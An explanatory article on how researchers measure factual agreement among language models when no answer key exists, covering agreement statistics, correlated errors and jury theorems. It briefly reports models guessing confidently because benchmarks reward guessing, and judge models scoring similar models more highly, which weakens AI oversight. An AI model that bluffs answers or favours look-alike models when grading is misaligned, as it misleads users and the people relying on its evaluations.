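# Measuring factual convergence across language models when the truth is contested or unknown

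## What does it mean for models to converge when there is no answer key?

Factual convergence is the tendency of different language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to give the same answers to factual questions. Researchers usually study it with an answer key, a set of accepted correct answers also called ground truth, which lets them check whether models that agree are also right. Many questions people ask chatbots have no answer key because they concern future events, science has not settled them, or reputable sources publish different figures. Chatbots normally answer these questions too, and when several give the same answer, it is unclear how strongly their agreement supports it.

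### How a factual answer comes out of a model

A language model takes in text and computes how probable each possible next word or word fragment is. To write an answer, the program picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers build a model in two stages. In pretraining, the program adjusts billions of internal numbers to better predict a very large collection of text, much of it from the internet. In post-training, developers use example conversations, human ratings and exercises with checkable answers to make the model answer questions usefully. Many chatbots also search the web before they reply.

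A fluent answer in this procedure may not rest on knowledge. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese model, for the first author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. Kalai and colleagues partly blame how developers test models. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so training for high scores encourages guessing. On questions without a key, a panel of models may therefore return a full set of confident answers where a blank would have been more honest.

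The format of a question affects the answers researchers get from a model. In a forced choice, the model must pick from a fixed list. Lenz's *Beyond Benchmarks*, a July 2026 study from a fact-checking platform, gave five leading models 1,000 claims from the platform's users and made them choose among True, Mostly True, Mixed, Mostly False and False, with no option to abstain. Free text leaves the wording to the model, which is closer to ordinary use but makes answers harder to compare. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared 850 pairs of answers to the same news questions, one in each format. Accuracy was about 11% to 22% lower in free text, depending on the model, but the ranking of the models stayed the same. Evidently, a list of options helps a model that could not have produced the answer unaided.

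A researcher can also ask the model for a probability, typically a number from 0 to 100 next to the answer. Another method, repeated sampling, is to ask the model the same question many times and count the answers, which can vary because the model picks words partly at random. The share of runs that give the most common answer can be a poor estimate of the probability that it is right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs that put each question to a model 50 times. On a set of graduate-level science questions, when at least 80% of the runs of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. This figure is out of date, since GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and newer models do far better on such questions, but a model can still repeat a wrong answer as consistently as a right one.

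A verdict is a model's answer to the question, which can be "true", "false", a figure or a named outcome. A credence is the probability a model assigns to a claim.

### Agreement, accuracy, calibration and convergence

The table below shows three invented models' verdicts on four claims, each followed in brackets by the model's credence that the claim is true.

| Claim | Model A | Model B | Model C | Answer key |
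|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venus is hotter than Mercury | true (90%) | true (95%) | true (80%) | true |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | true (90%) | true (85%) | true (70%) | false |
| Kilimanjaro is in Kenya | true (90%) | false (20%) | false (30%) | false |
| 2027 will be warmer worldwide than 2026 | true (65%) | true (60%) | true (60%) | none yet |

Agreement is how similar the answers of two or more models are at one time, whether or not they are correct. Models B and C agree on all four claims, and model A differs from both on Kilimanjaro. Comparing three pairs of models on four claims gives twelve comparisons, of which ten match, so agreement is 83%.

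Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the key. Model A gets one of the three marked claims right, and models B and C get two. All three models agree on the claim about Sydney, and all three are wrong. They also all agree on the claim about the temperature of 2027, but their accuracy on it can't be calculated because the key has no answer for it.

A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out to be true. For example, about 70% of the claims it rates at 70% should be true. Model A gave 90% to three claims that have an answer key, and only one of them is true. This suggests poor calibration, though a fair judgment would need hundreds of claims. A well-calibrated model can still be uninformative. If a model gave each of those three claims a probability of one third, it would match the frequency exactly but wouldn't help anyone identify the true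 claim.

Convergence is agreement that rises over time or across model generations, or that gathers around an outside standard such as expert opinion. A single round of answers cannot show a rise. Suppose model A's successor answers "false" on Kilimanjaro. All twelve comparisons now match, and the models have converged on the correct answer. If the successors of B and C had switched to "true" instead, agreement would have risen by the same amount, but accuracy would have fallen.

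Models can agree closely with each other whether or not they agree with an outside measure. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) used older and newer models from OpenAI and Google to measure features of transcripts. For a ratio defined by a fixed counting rule, the correlation between the two companies' models rose from 0.37 with the older models to 0.61 with the newer ones (1 would be a perfect match). Both companies' models also moved closer to the correct values given by the rule, partly because they got much better at counting the length of a transcript. For evasive language, the correlation between the companies' models was already 0.91 and rose to 0.92, but their correlation with the traditional measure of evasiveness stayed near 0.10. The traditional measure is an older method, not an answer key, so the low correlation could reflect a flaw in the models or in the method, and the models'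 close agreement with each other doesn't show which.

Disagreement is easier to interpret. The split over Kilimanjaro proves, even without an answer key, that at least one model is wrong. Lenz applies the same reasoning to the 997 claims with a full set of usable verdicts. The five models disagreed on 63% of them, so Lenz infers that at least one verdict on each of those claims should be wrong. This inference is a little too strong for claims on the border between two labels, such as True and Mostly True. Since no human had labelled the claims, the study reports no accuracy for any model. The models may share any number of mistakes on the 37% of claims on which all five agreed.

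### Three ways for a key to be missing

*Knowledge of Knowledge* (2023) sorted questions without a known answer into several classes, including questions about the future, unsolved problems and controversial questions. Its controversial class covers subjective matters, such as the meaning of true happiness. A dispute between two statistical sources is factual, so for the study of convergence it belongs with future events and unsolved problems. These three kinds of question lack an answer key for different reasons: the answer does not exist yet, the evidence is inconclusive, or competent sources disagree.

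"Will 2027 be warmer worldwide than 2026?" is a question about a future event. Climate agencies will publish their averages for 2027 early in 2028, and researchers can then score every verdict and credence that models gave beforehand. Whoever writes the question only has to specify in advance which temperature record will be used. With enough such questions, researchers can measure calibration in the ordinary way and apply scoring rules, which are formulas that calculate a score from a stated probability and an outcome. Agreement between models on a future event therefore remains unexplained only until the outcome is known.

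The question "Did microbes ever live on Mars?" has a true answer, but present evidence does not settle it. A rock sample may settle it in ten years, or the question may stay open for good. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 500 questions that had gone unanswered for at least two years on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. Automatic checks weed out weak answers, and experts examine the rest on a public platform, with no deadline. When the test launched in August 2025, the best model passed the automatic checks on 15% of the questions, and human reviewers had already confirmed some of those answers as correct. So some open questions can eventually be marked, but nobody can say beforehand which ones or when. If every model firmly answered "yes" to the Mars question today, that would be odd even if the answer later proved right, because present evidence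 does not justify it.

The number of people Covid-19 killed in India in 2020 and 2021 is disputed. One way to measure it is to count the deaths that the authorities recorded as Covid-19 deaths. Another is to estimate excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number demographers would have expected without the pandemic. The two methods give figures that differ several-fold. Part of the gap is factual, because the official count missed many deaths, and part is a matter of definition, because excess deaths also include people who died because hospitals were full. Two models could therefore disagree widely even if each faithfully reported a competent source, or agree only because they drew on the same source. Better records could narrow the factual part of the gap, but someone would still have to decide which deaths count as killed by Covid-19 before any figure could serve as the answer key.

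Identical answers from five models therefore call for different treatment in the three cases. For the temperature of 2027, the sensible step is to record the answers and wait for the measurement. For life on Mars, a researcher can ask whether any verdict was warranted. For the Indian death toll, a researcher has to establish which quantity each model reported before comparing the numbers.

### Two readings of agreement

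Suppose that ten models, prompted separately, all put the chance of past life on Mars at about 70%. Their agreement supports that estimate if they arrived at it independently from the evidence. If they are similar systems that repeat the same source or share the same tendency, the ten answers provide little more evidence than one would.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a small calculation to show how much it matters whether models make the same mistakes. If one model wrongly accepts 10% of false claims and another wrongly accepts 5%, and their mistakes are independent, both will accept 0.5% of false claims (10% of 5%). If the worse model also makes all of the better model's mistakes, both will accept 5%. Each model is as accurate as before, but they now agree on ten times as many false claims. Models have correlated errors when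 they make mistakes on the same questions more often than chance and their error rates would predict. Such errors are common. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models on one leaderboard both missed a four-option question, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' errors in forecasting future events.

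Models can agree because they learned a claim from a common source. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of text, so a figure that thousands of web pages copy from one report can reach every model. The figure may well be correct, but the models' agreement adds nothing to the credibility of the original report.

Models can also agree out of habit, and the clearest evidence comes from questions that have no correct answer. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to pick a word, any word, and 46% of the replies were "serendipity". Asked to name a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time. Word frequency does not explain the pattern, since "serendipity" ranks 113th by frequency among the 122 different words that the models chose. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) showed models a string of random characters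 and told them to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models matched more often than chance, with correlations as high as 0.35. There was no truth to find in either experiment, so the agreement must have come from the models' makeup and training. On a factual question, evidence can also pull the answers together, and neither experiment measures how much of the agreement on, say, a medical claim is habit, but both show that models can agree without a correct answer to agree on. Caution may be a habit as well. If post-training rewards a careful tone on contested subjects, ten models may all call a question uncertain without any of them having weighed the evidence.

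A rise in agreement over the years can be read in the same two ways. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared the sentences that models and human readers highlighted in the same documents. Two models from 2024 overlapped by 0.056 more than chance, and two from 2026 by 0.178. Agreement between models and readers also rose, but it stopped at the level that two readers reach with each other, while the models kept growing more alike. Highlighting is a matter of taste, so the later models cannot have been closing in on a correct answer. Model families also do not all move in the same direction. In Parikh's census, the GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen families gave more typical answers with successive releases, whereas the fifth generation of Claude moved back towards less typical ones.

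Researchers can't tell the two readings apart from the models' answers alone, but they can use three substitutes for the answer key. With later resolution, they wait for the event or finding that fixes the answer, then score the models' earlier verdicts and credences against it. With an expert panel, they compare the models' answers with the spread of answers from a defined group of specialists. In a comparison of evidential status, the models judge how well the available evidence settles a question (for example, settled, leaning one way, disputed or unstudied) instead of answering it.

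## How is agreement between models measured?

The simplest measure of agreement between models is raw agreement, the share of their verdicts that match. It requires no answer key, but it includes matches that would happen by chance and treats a near miss the same as a flat contradiction. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) describes both weaknesses for doctors who rate the same scans. Statisticians who studied human raters developed measures that correct one or both weaknesses, and researchers now apply them to language models.

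### Verdicts

Cohen's kappa compares the agreement of two raters with the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two models agree on everything, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often. Chance agreement is how often the models would be expected to agree if each kept its own totals of "true" and "false" answers but assigned them at random.

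Suppose two models judge 100 claims and answer "true" almost every time:

| | Model B: true | Model B: false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: true | 88 | 5 | 93 |
| Model A: false | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 93 | 7 | 100 |

Suppose two models judge the same 100 claims. Both answer "true" on 88 and "false" on 2, so raw agreement is 90%. Each model answers "true" on 93 claims, so by chance both would answer "true" on 0.93 × 0.93 = 86.5% of the claims and "false" on 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.5%, for a chance agreement of 87%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.90 − 0.87) ÷ (1 − 0.87) = 0.23. If each model had answered "true" on half the claims and the two had still disagreed on ten, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.80.

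Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. The low figure still reflects real disagreement in the table, where at least one model answered "false" on 12 claims but both did on only two. The models agree that most claims are true but rarely agree on which ones are false.

The paradox also occurs in panels of models. In *Polistemics*, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) had three small models judge whether chatbots described the positions of German and Dutch parties impartially. The judges were unanimous on 93% of the items, but Fleiss' kappa, which applies the same idea to three or more raters, was only 0.29 because about 97% of the verdicts were passes.

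Peters and colleagues therefore also report Gwet's AC1, which was about 0.95. AC1 has the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two possible answers, the estimate is twice the share of "true" times the share of "false". For the table above, that gives 2 × 0.93 × 0.07 = 0.13, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.13) ÷ (1 − 0.13) = 0.89. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) report the same paradox among three evaluators who classified 57 clinical trials. The evaluators agreed on one feature 84% of the time, with a kappa of 0.04 and an AC1 of 0.88. Zec, Soriani and colleagues suggest that AC1 might always be appropriate.

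That advice goes too far for language models, because a shared habit of answering "true" is enough to produce a high AC1. Suppose two models ignore the claims and each answers "true" at random 93% of the time. They will match on 87% of the claims. Kappa will be 0, as it should be, but AC1 will be 0.85. Zec and colleagues note that answers can be lopsided because most cases really belong to one category or because the raters lean towards it whatever the case. Without an answer key, a researcher usually can't tell which applies, so it is safest to publish the share of each verdict together with raw agreement, kappa and AC1.

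Many studies use a scale with intermediate steps, such as Mostly True. Krippendorff's alpha suits these scales because it can give more weight to larger mismatches:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of models and can be computed even when some answers are missing. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the version for ordered scales, the distance between two labels depends on how many answers in the whole dataset fall between them.

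### Credences

Comparing true-or-false verdicts can misrepresent how much two models differ. Models that give a claim probabilities of 51% and 49% return opposite verdicts although they barely differ, while models that give it 99% and 51% return the same verdict. Comparing the probabilities themselves, called credences, avoids this problem. The simplest measure is the mean absolute difference, which is the average gap between the two models' credences over all claims. If model A gives a claim 90% and model B gives it 60%, the gap for that claim is 30 percentage points.

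Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far each model's probabilities lie from the average of the two. Here the average is 75% for "true" and 25% for "false". The calculation, with logarithms to base 2, has three steps:

- Model A: 0.9 × log(0.9 ÷ 0.75) + 0.1 × log(0.1 ÷ 0.25) = 0.105
- Model B: 0.6 × log(0.6 ÷ 0.75) + 0.4 × log(0.4 ÷ 0.25) = 0.078
- Divergence: the mean of the two, about 0.09

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 when two models have identical credences and 1 when they are certain of opposite answers. Some researchers report its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0.30 for this pair.

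The divergence, unlike the plain difference, depends on where the two credences lie. A 30-point gap gives a divergence of 0.07 between 35% and 65% but 0.15 between 69% and 99%. This is sensible if near-certainty is a much stronger claim than a good chance. The divergence also works for questions with many possible outcomes, such as which of six candidates will win. Correlation is a poor measure of agreement because it would be a perfect 1 even if model B's credence were always 20 points below model A's.

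### The Lenz study

The five models in Lenz's study came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and xAI. They placed each of the 997 claims on the scale from True to False and rated their confidence in each verdict from 1 to 10.

| Result | Value |
|---|---|
| Claims on which the five models were not unanimous | 63% |
| Average raw agreement between two models | 64% |
| Claims with all verdicts identical or one step apart | 77% |
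| Claims with verdicts two or more steps apart | 23% |
| Claims that received both True and False | 3% |
| Alpha for verdicts | 0.77 |
| Alpha for confidence | 0.44 |

Lenz's web page leads with the first figure and the words "top AI models don't agree on the answer". The second and third figures are just as accurate but sound more reassuring. The second is the average of ten published figures, one for each pair of models, which range from 49% to 76%. Unanimity is a strict test, and it gets stricter with every model added to the panel. If five models each independently departed from the usual verdict on one claim in ten, they would be unanimous on only 59% of claims.

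An alpha of 0.77 can also be interpreted in two ways. Krippendorff advises researchers to rely only on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80. On Landis and Koch's popular scale for kappa, described in *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement. They admitted that their cut-offs were arbitrary.

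Alpha is fairly high, at 0.77, because most mismatches were small. The verdicts differed by a single step on 40% of the claims. Given how often the models used each label, the ordered version of alpha gives a mismatch between True and False four times the weight of one between True and Mostly True. Fleiss' kappa, another standard measure, gives all mismatches the same weight. Calculated from Lenz's published figures, kappa is (0.635 − 0.313) ÷ (1 − 0.313), or about 0.47, well below alpha for the same verdicts.

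Some of the disagreement concerns labels more than facts. Google's Gemini called 60% of the claims True and 7% Mostly True, whereas Perplexity's Sonar called 32% True and 28% Mostly True. When at least three models chose True or at least three chose False, the other models chose the same label about half the time. When at least three chose the same one of the three middle labels, the others agreed on 5% to 11% of claims. The panel's answers ranged from True to False on the claim "Slavery is illegal in every country in the world". The answer depends partly on whether slavery counts as illegal in a country that has abolished it but has no criminal law against it.

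A single coefficient can hide such consistent leanings, which can matter a great deal. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, had eight models mark pupils' essays from a trial of a reading programme. The programme appeared to help whichever model's marks were used, but the estimated effects ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, all below the 0.44 estimated from human markers' scores.

Alpha for confidence is low partly because the models used the scale differently. Gemini gave itself the top score on 69% of claims, compared with 18% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Gemini never gave a score from 2 to 7, but it gave 24 answers the lowest score, always with a verdict of True or False, which looks more like a misreading of the scale than doubt. Still, confidence was informative when Lenz combined the scores. On the 451 claims that every model rated 9 or 10, verdicts differed by two or more steps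 only 3% of the time. Yet alpha for the verdicts on those claims was 0.73, slightly lower than for the whole set. Alpha depends on the mix of verdicts as well as the number of mismatches, so it can fall even when the models agree more often.

The study's lead author is chief executive of Lenz, a fact-checking company with an interest in showing that one chatbot's verdict is not enough. Lenz has published its data and code, so others can check the figures. The claims are the most recent eligible ones that users submitted, not a random sample. Users often send several claims about the same news event and may be more likely to submit claims they find puzzling. The 63% figure therefore describes these claims and is weak evidence of how often models would differ on the questions people ordinarily ask.

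### Choices that change the result

Forced-choice questions can hide a model's uncertainty by recording a definite answer. Free-text answers have to be compared for meaning, and researchers often use another model to do this. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. A judge model's similarity to the models being compared could therefore affect how much agreement is measured.

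Researchers also need a rule for counting refusals. For example, suppose two models are given 100 claims. Both answer 80 of them and match on 72, both decline ten, and only one declines each of the last ten. If researchers drop every claim that either model declined, agreement is 72 out of 80, or 90%. If "declined" counts as a verdict, agreement is 82%. If refusals never count as matches, it is 72%. Lenz ruled out abstention because some models had refused claims in early tests while others always answered. Even so, Claude Fable 5 returned no valid output on 145 claims. Lenz gave those claims to an older Claude model, whose answers appear in the results under Fable 5's name.

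Hedged answers raise a similar problem because a coder could file "probably true, but the evidence is thin" under True, Mostly True or Mixed. Peters and colleagues split the decision into yes-or-no questions, including whether an answer commits to a definite position and whether it expresses doubt. Two answers can then be coded as agreeing on the position but differing in whether they express doubt.

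The wording of the prompt also affects agreement. Lenz's platform first rewrote users' claims to remove ambiguous and emotional language, which probably raised agreement because each claim had fewer possible readings. The prompt included a definition of every label and an instruction to judge the claim as of the date the user submitted it. Without a date, two models could give different verdicts on a changing fact only because one had newer information.

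Search access can raise agreement between models if they find the same page, or lower it if they find pages that report different facts. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* studied six chatbots' answers about the news. It found that nine of the ten most-cited websites were mainly in English, with English Wikipedia first, even though most of the news services in the study published in other languages. English-language sources may give different figures from the original local report. Lenz tried to keep its own site out of the models' searches, but the site appeared among the sources in 39 of 5,000 runs. In ten of those, the model cited Lenz's own verdict on the claim it was judging.

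A model's answers can also depend on how it is accessed. When the British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested three Gemini models through Google's developer interface, Google objected that the models were out of date and that its public website debunked the claims used in the test.

Finally, a model may give different answers to the same question. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. It found a handful of clear failures to answer consistently, though the models were reliable on many questions. If a model answers "true" to a claim in 90% of runs and "false" in the rest, two of its runs will match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A second model with the same tendency would also match the first 82% of the time, so the 18% disagreement is not evidence that the models differ.

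Repeated runs therefore show how much of the disagreement between models could be noise. On average, two models can't match each other more often than the mean of the rates at which they match themselves. If two models each repeat their own verdict 90% of the time and match each other 85% of the time, differences between them account for only five points of disagreement. Lenz ran each claim once per model, so nobody can say how much of its 63% is noise. But noise probably doesn't explain all such disagreement. When Yang and Wang fixed the prompts and switched off the random choice of words, the top models still gave different answers to 16% to 38% of the questions in two standard tests.

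### Rising agreement and rising accuracy

To measure convergence over time, a researcher has to repeat the measurement with the same questions, labels, prompt and search settings. Lenz published an earlier version of its study in May 2026 but changed the scale, prompt and models for the later one, so it warns readers not to compare the numbers.

Even in a perfectly repeated study, models will agree more as they get better at answering. If two models each answer a yes/no question correctly with probability p, and their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². At p = 0.7, that is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. At p = 0.9, it is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. Raw agreement rises by 24 percentage points only because both models are more accurate, since their errors are still independent.

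Kappa does not remove this effect. If half the claims are true and the models make errors equally often on true and false claims, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa rises from 0.16 to 0.64. Jensen-Shannon divergence has the same drawback. Goel and colleagues note that more accurate models put more probability on the same correct options, which reduces the divergence between them.

Accuracy also affects how to interpret the disagreement Yang and Wang found between top models, which they present as a sign of deep differences hidden behind similar scores. On the harder of their two tests, a set of four-option science questions, those models differed on 17% to 32% of the items. Two models with independent errors would differ on 48% if each were right 70% of the time, and on about 35% if each were right 80% of the time. Unless the top models were more than 80% accurate, they agreed more often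 than models with independent errors would have.

Goel and colleagues designed Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA) to separate agreement from accuracy. It uses the same formula as kappa but defines observed agreement and agreement expected by chance differently. To calculate observed agreement, the researcher multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option, adds up the products for each question, and averages these sums over all questions. The result is the chance that one answer drawn from each model would match. If the models give no probabilities, each chosen answer is given a probability of 100%.

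The chance agreement in CAPA is the agreement of two independent models with the same accuracy as the real ones:

chance agreement = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) ÷ (number of options − 1)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. The first term covers cases where both models are right, and the second covers cases where both pick the same wrong option, assuming that all wrong options are equally likely to be picked. A yes/no question has only one wrong option, so the formula becomes the p² + (1 − p)² above.

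Suppose two older models are each right on 70% of yes/no questions and agree on 70%. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 58%, so their CAPA is (0.70 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.29. Two newer models are each right on 90% and agree on 87%, so their CAPA is (0.87 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.28. Raw agreement is 17 points higher, but CAPA is almost unchanged because the newer models' higher accuracy accounts for the increase. Goel and colleagues used CAPA to show that more capable models share more errors, which raw agreement could not have established.

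A positive CAPA does not prove that two models share a flaw, because some questions are harder for every model. Suppose half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and the other half are so hard that both guess independently. Each model is right 75% of the time, and they agree on 75% of the questions. CAPA is (0.75 − 0.625) ÷ (1 − 0.625) = 0.33, even though neither model's errors influence the other's. Goel and colleagues checked whether difficulty explained the trend they found and saw only slightly more similarity on harder questions.

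The main obstacle to using CAPA on open questions is that it needs an answer key. A researcher can compute the observed agreement without one, but the agreement expected by chance depends on how often the models are right. Two models that agree on 82% of yes/no questions have a CAPA of 0 if both are 90% accurate and 0.64 if both are 50% accurate. The same level of agreement could therefore come from accurate models that err independently or from inaccurate models that share most of their mistakes.

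Anchor questions can partly make up for the missing answers. These are questions with known answers that a researcher mixes in among the open ones, matching them as closely as possible in subject, format and difficulty. The researcher then uses the models' accuracy on the anchors to estimate their accuracy on the open questions. If the two sets are poorly matched, the resulting CAPA estimate can be far off. Suppose two models are right on 80% of the anchors, which implies a chance agreement of 0.68, and agree on 85% of the open questions. Their estimated CAPA is 0.53. If their real accuracy on the open questions were 60%, the correct figure would be 0.69, and if it were 90%, it would be 0.17.

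Anchor questions, which have known answers, are hard to match to open questions. They tend to be easier, and a model may have read the answers in training or may find them by searching. For forecasts, good anchors are events that happened after the models were trained, with search switched off. For science, researchers can use claims that a recent finding has settled. If a newer model has learned the answers to last year's anchors, its measured accuracy will rise even if it is no better on open questions. The estimate of chance agreement will then be too high and CAPA too low, which could hide a real increase in shared errors. A study of convergence therefore needs new anchors for each generation of models, and somebody has to judge whether the new set is as hard as the old one.

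## How much does agreement between models say about the truth?

The case for trusting agreement goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group that votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. The theorem assumes that each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that the voters are independent, so one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of nine 90% of the time.

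A unanimous vote is stronger evidence than a split one. Suppose true and false claims are equally common, and nine voters err independently, each judging 70% of true claims and 70% of false claims correctly. When all nine call a claim true, the odds that it is true are (0.7 ÷ 0.3)⁹, or about 2,000 to 1. Agreement among language models is much weaker evidence than this because their errors are not independent.

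### Voters and witnesses

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes because of common causes, such as misleading evidence they all saw. Voting separately therefore does not make them independent. Similarly, two chatbots that have no contact may have learned a false claim from the same web page.

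Philosophers arrived at the same condition by thinking about witnesses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes a debate that began with C. I. Lewis, who argued in 1946 that several unreliable witnesses can make a story highly probable by telling it independently. A false witness could tell any of many stories, so several would be unlikely to tell the same one by chance. Laurence BonJour claimed in 1985 that this works even if no witness has any credibility alone. Erik Olsson proved in 2002 that it doesn't, on the standard definitions of independence and credibility. Independent agreement can only strengthen support that each report already gives.

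Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and each witness is twice as likely to assert it if it is true as if it is false. If three independent witnesses all assert it, the odds rise to 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1. If the second and third witnesses only repeat the first, the odds reach only 2 to 1. If each witness is equally likely to assert the claim whether or not it is true, the odds stay at 1 to 1 however many agree. Olsson, like Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in 2003, represents testimony as a list of reports, so three reports of one claim differ from a single report, and how much the extra reports add depends on how independent they are.

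Lewis's argument also implies that agreement on an exact figure should count for more than agreement on "yes", since there are many more wrong figures to choose from. This holds only if wrong answers tend to differ from each other. Language models can converge on the same answer even when they have many options. In Parikh's census, nearly half the replies to "pick a word" were "serendipity".

### The effective number of votes

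Most panels fall between full independence and copying. The effective number of votes measures where a panel falls in this range. It is the number of independent voters whose average would be as stable as the panel's. To derive it, mark each vote 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and assume all voters are wrong equally often. Let v be the variance of one voter's marks, k the number of voters, and r the average correlation between two voters' errors.

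- The variance of the total number of errors is k × v for the single votes plus k × (k − 1) × r × v for the pairs.
- Dividing by k² gives the variance of the panel's average, v × (1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k.
- The average of n independent votes has a variance of v ÷ n.
- The two variances are equal when n = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r).

The effective number of votes is k when r is 0 and one when r is 1. The formula comes from survey sampling, where Leslie Kish used it in 1965 for respondents who resemble their neighbours. For voting, *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) credits the underlying result to Boland and Ladha.

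Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine language models. The panel's effective number of votes is therefore 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. A hundred models with the same average correlation would have only 2.52 effective votes, and a panel of any size could not exceed 1 ÷ 0.391, or just under 2.6.

Panels with the same average correlation between their models' errors can differ in how often all the models are wrong together. Suppose three models each miss two of four questions, and each pair has exactly one miss in common. Every correlation is then zero, because two independent models that are each wrong half the time would also both be wrong on one question in four. If the common miss is the same question for every pair, all three models get that question wrong, but if it is a different question for each pair,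 the three models never all miss the same question.

Real panels seem to fail together more often than the correlations between models suggest. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. This is only a small number of problems, and any mistakes in the answer key or automatic marking would count against every model at once. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a unanimous panel's reliability by its effective number of votes alone.

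### Nine judges and a hundred people

Kohli tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. For each pair of sentences, the models classified the second as following from the first, contradicting it, or neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli used their most common label as the answer key. The main test (MNLI) had 1,000 items, divided equally between those with low, moderate and high disagreement among people. Kohli repeated the test on a second set of sentence pairs (SNLI) and on a task that involved choosing the better of two explanations of a short story (AlphaNLI).

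| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation of errors | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| Effective votes, nine models | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy of the panel's majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Accuracy predicted for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Effective votes, ten human labels | 5.79 | 4.78 | 4.03 |

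The panel scored 0.2 points higher than its best member on the main test, which is within the noise, and lower than its best member on the other two. The nine models were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 main items and right on 290 of those, or 90.9%. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right on 99.99% of unanimous items. On another 22 items, all nine models were wrong but split between the two wrong labels.

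Changing the wording of the prompt, the order of the labels or the randomness of the output left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94, because their errors became more alike.

The human figures in the last row imply an average correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16 between two people's errors, against 0.33 to 0.39 for two models, which suggests that people make more varied mistakes. However, the comparison favours people in two ways. First, Kohli drew ten labels at random for each item from the hundred available, rather than following the same ten people through the test. This removes any correlation between particular people who share a background or a way of reading the task. Second, the answer key is the majority view of the same crowd, so if models consistently apply a label differently from the crowd, each difference counts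 as a shared error. That probably happened to some extent, since 51% of the mistakes on items that all nine models missed were wrong answers of "contradiction".

### Shared wrong answers

Kohli's result concerns nine models and one broad type of task. Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions and a test in which models rated job applicants' CVs. On the smaller leaderboard, which had 71 models, they found that two mistaken models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. On the larger one, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

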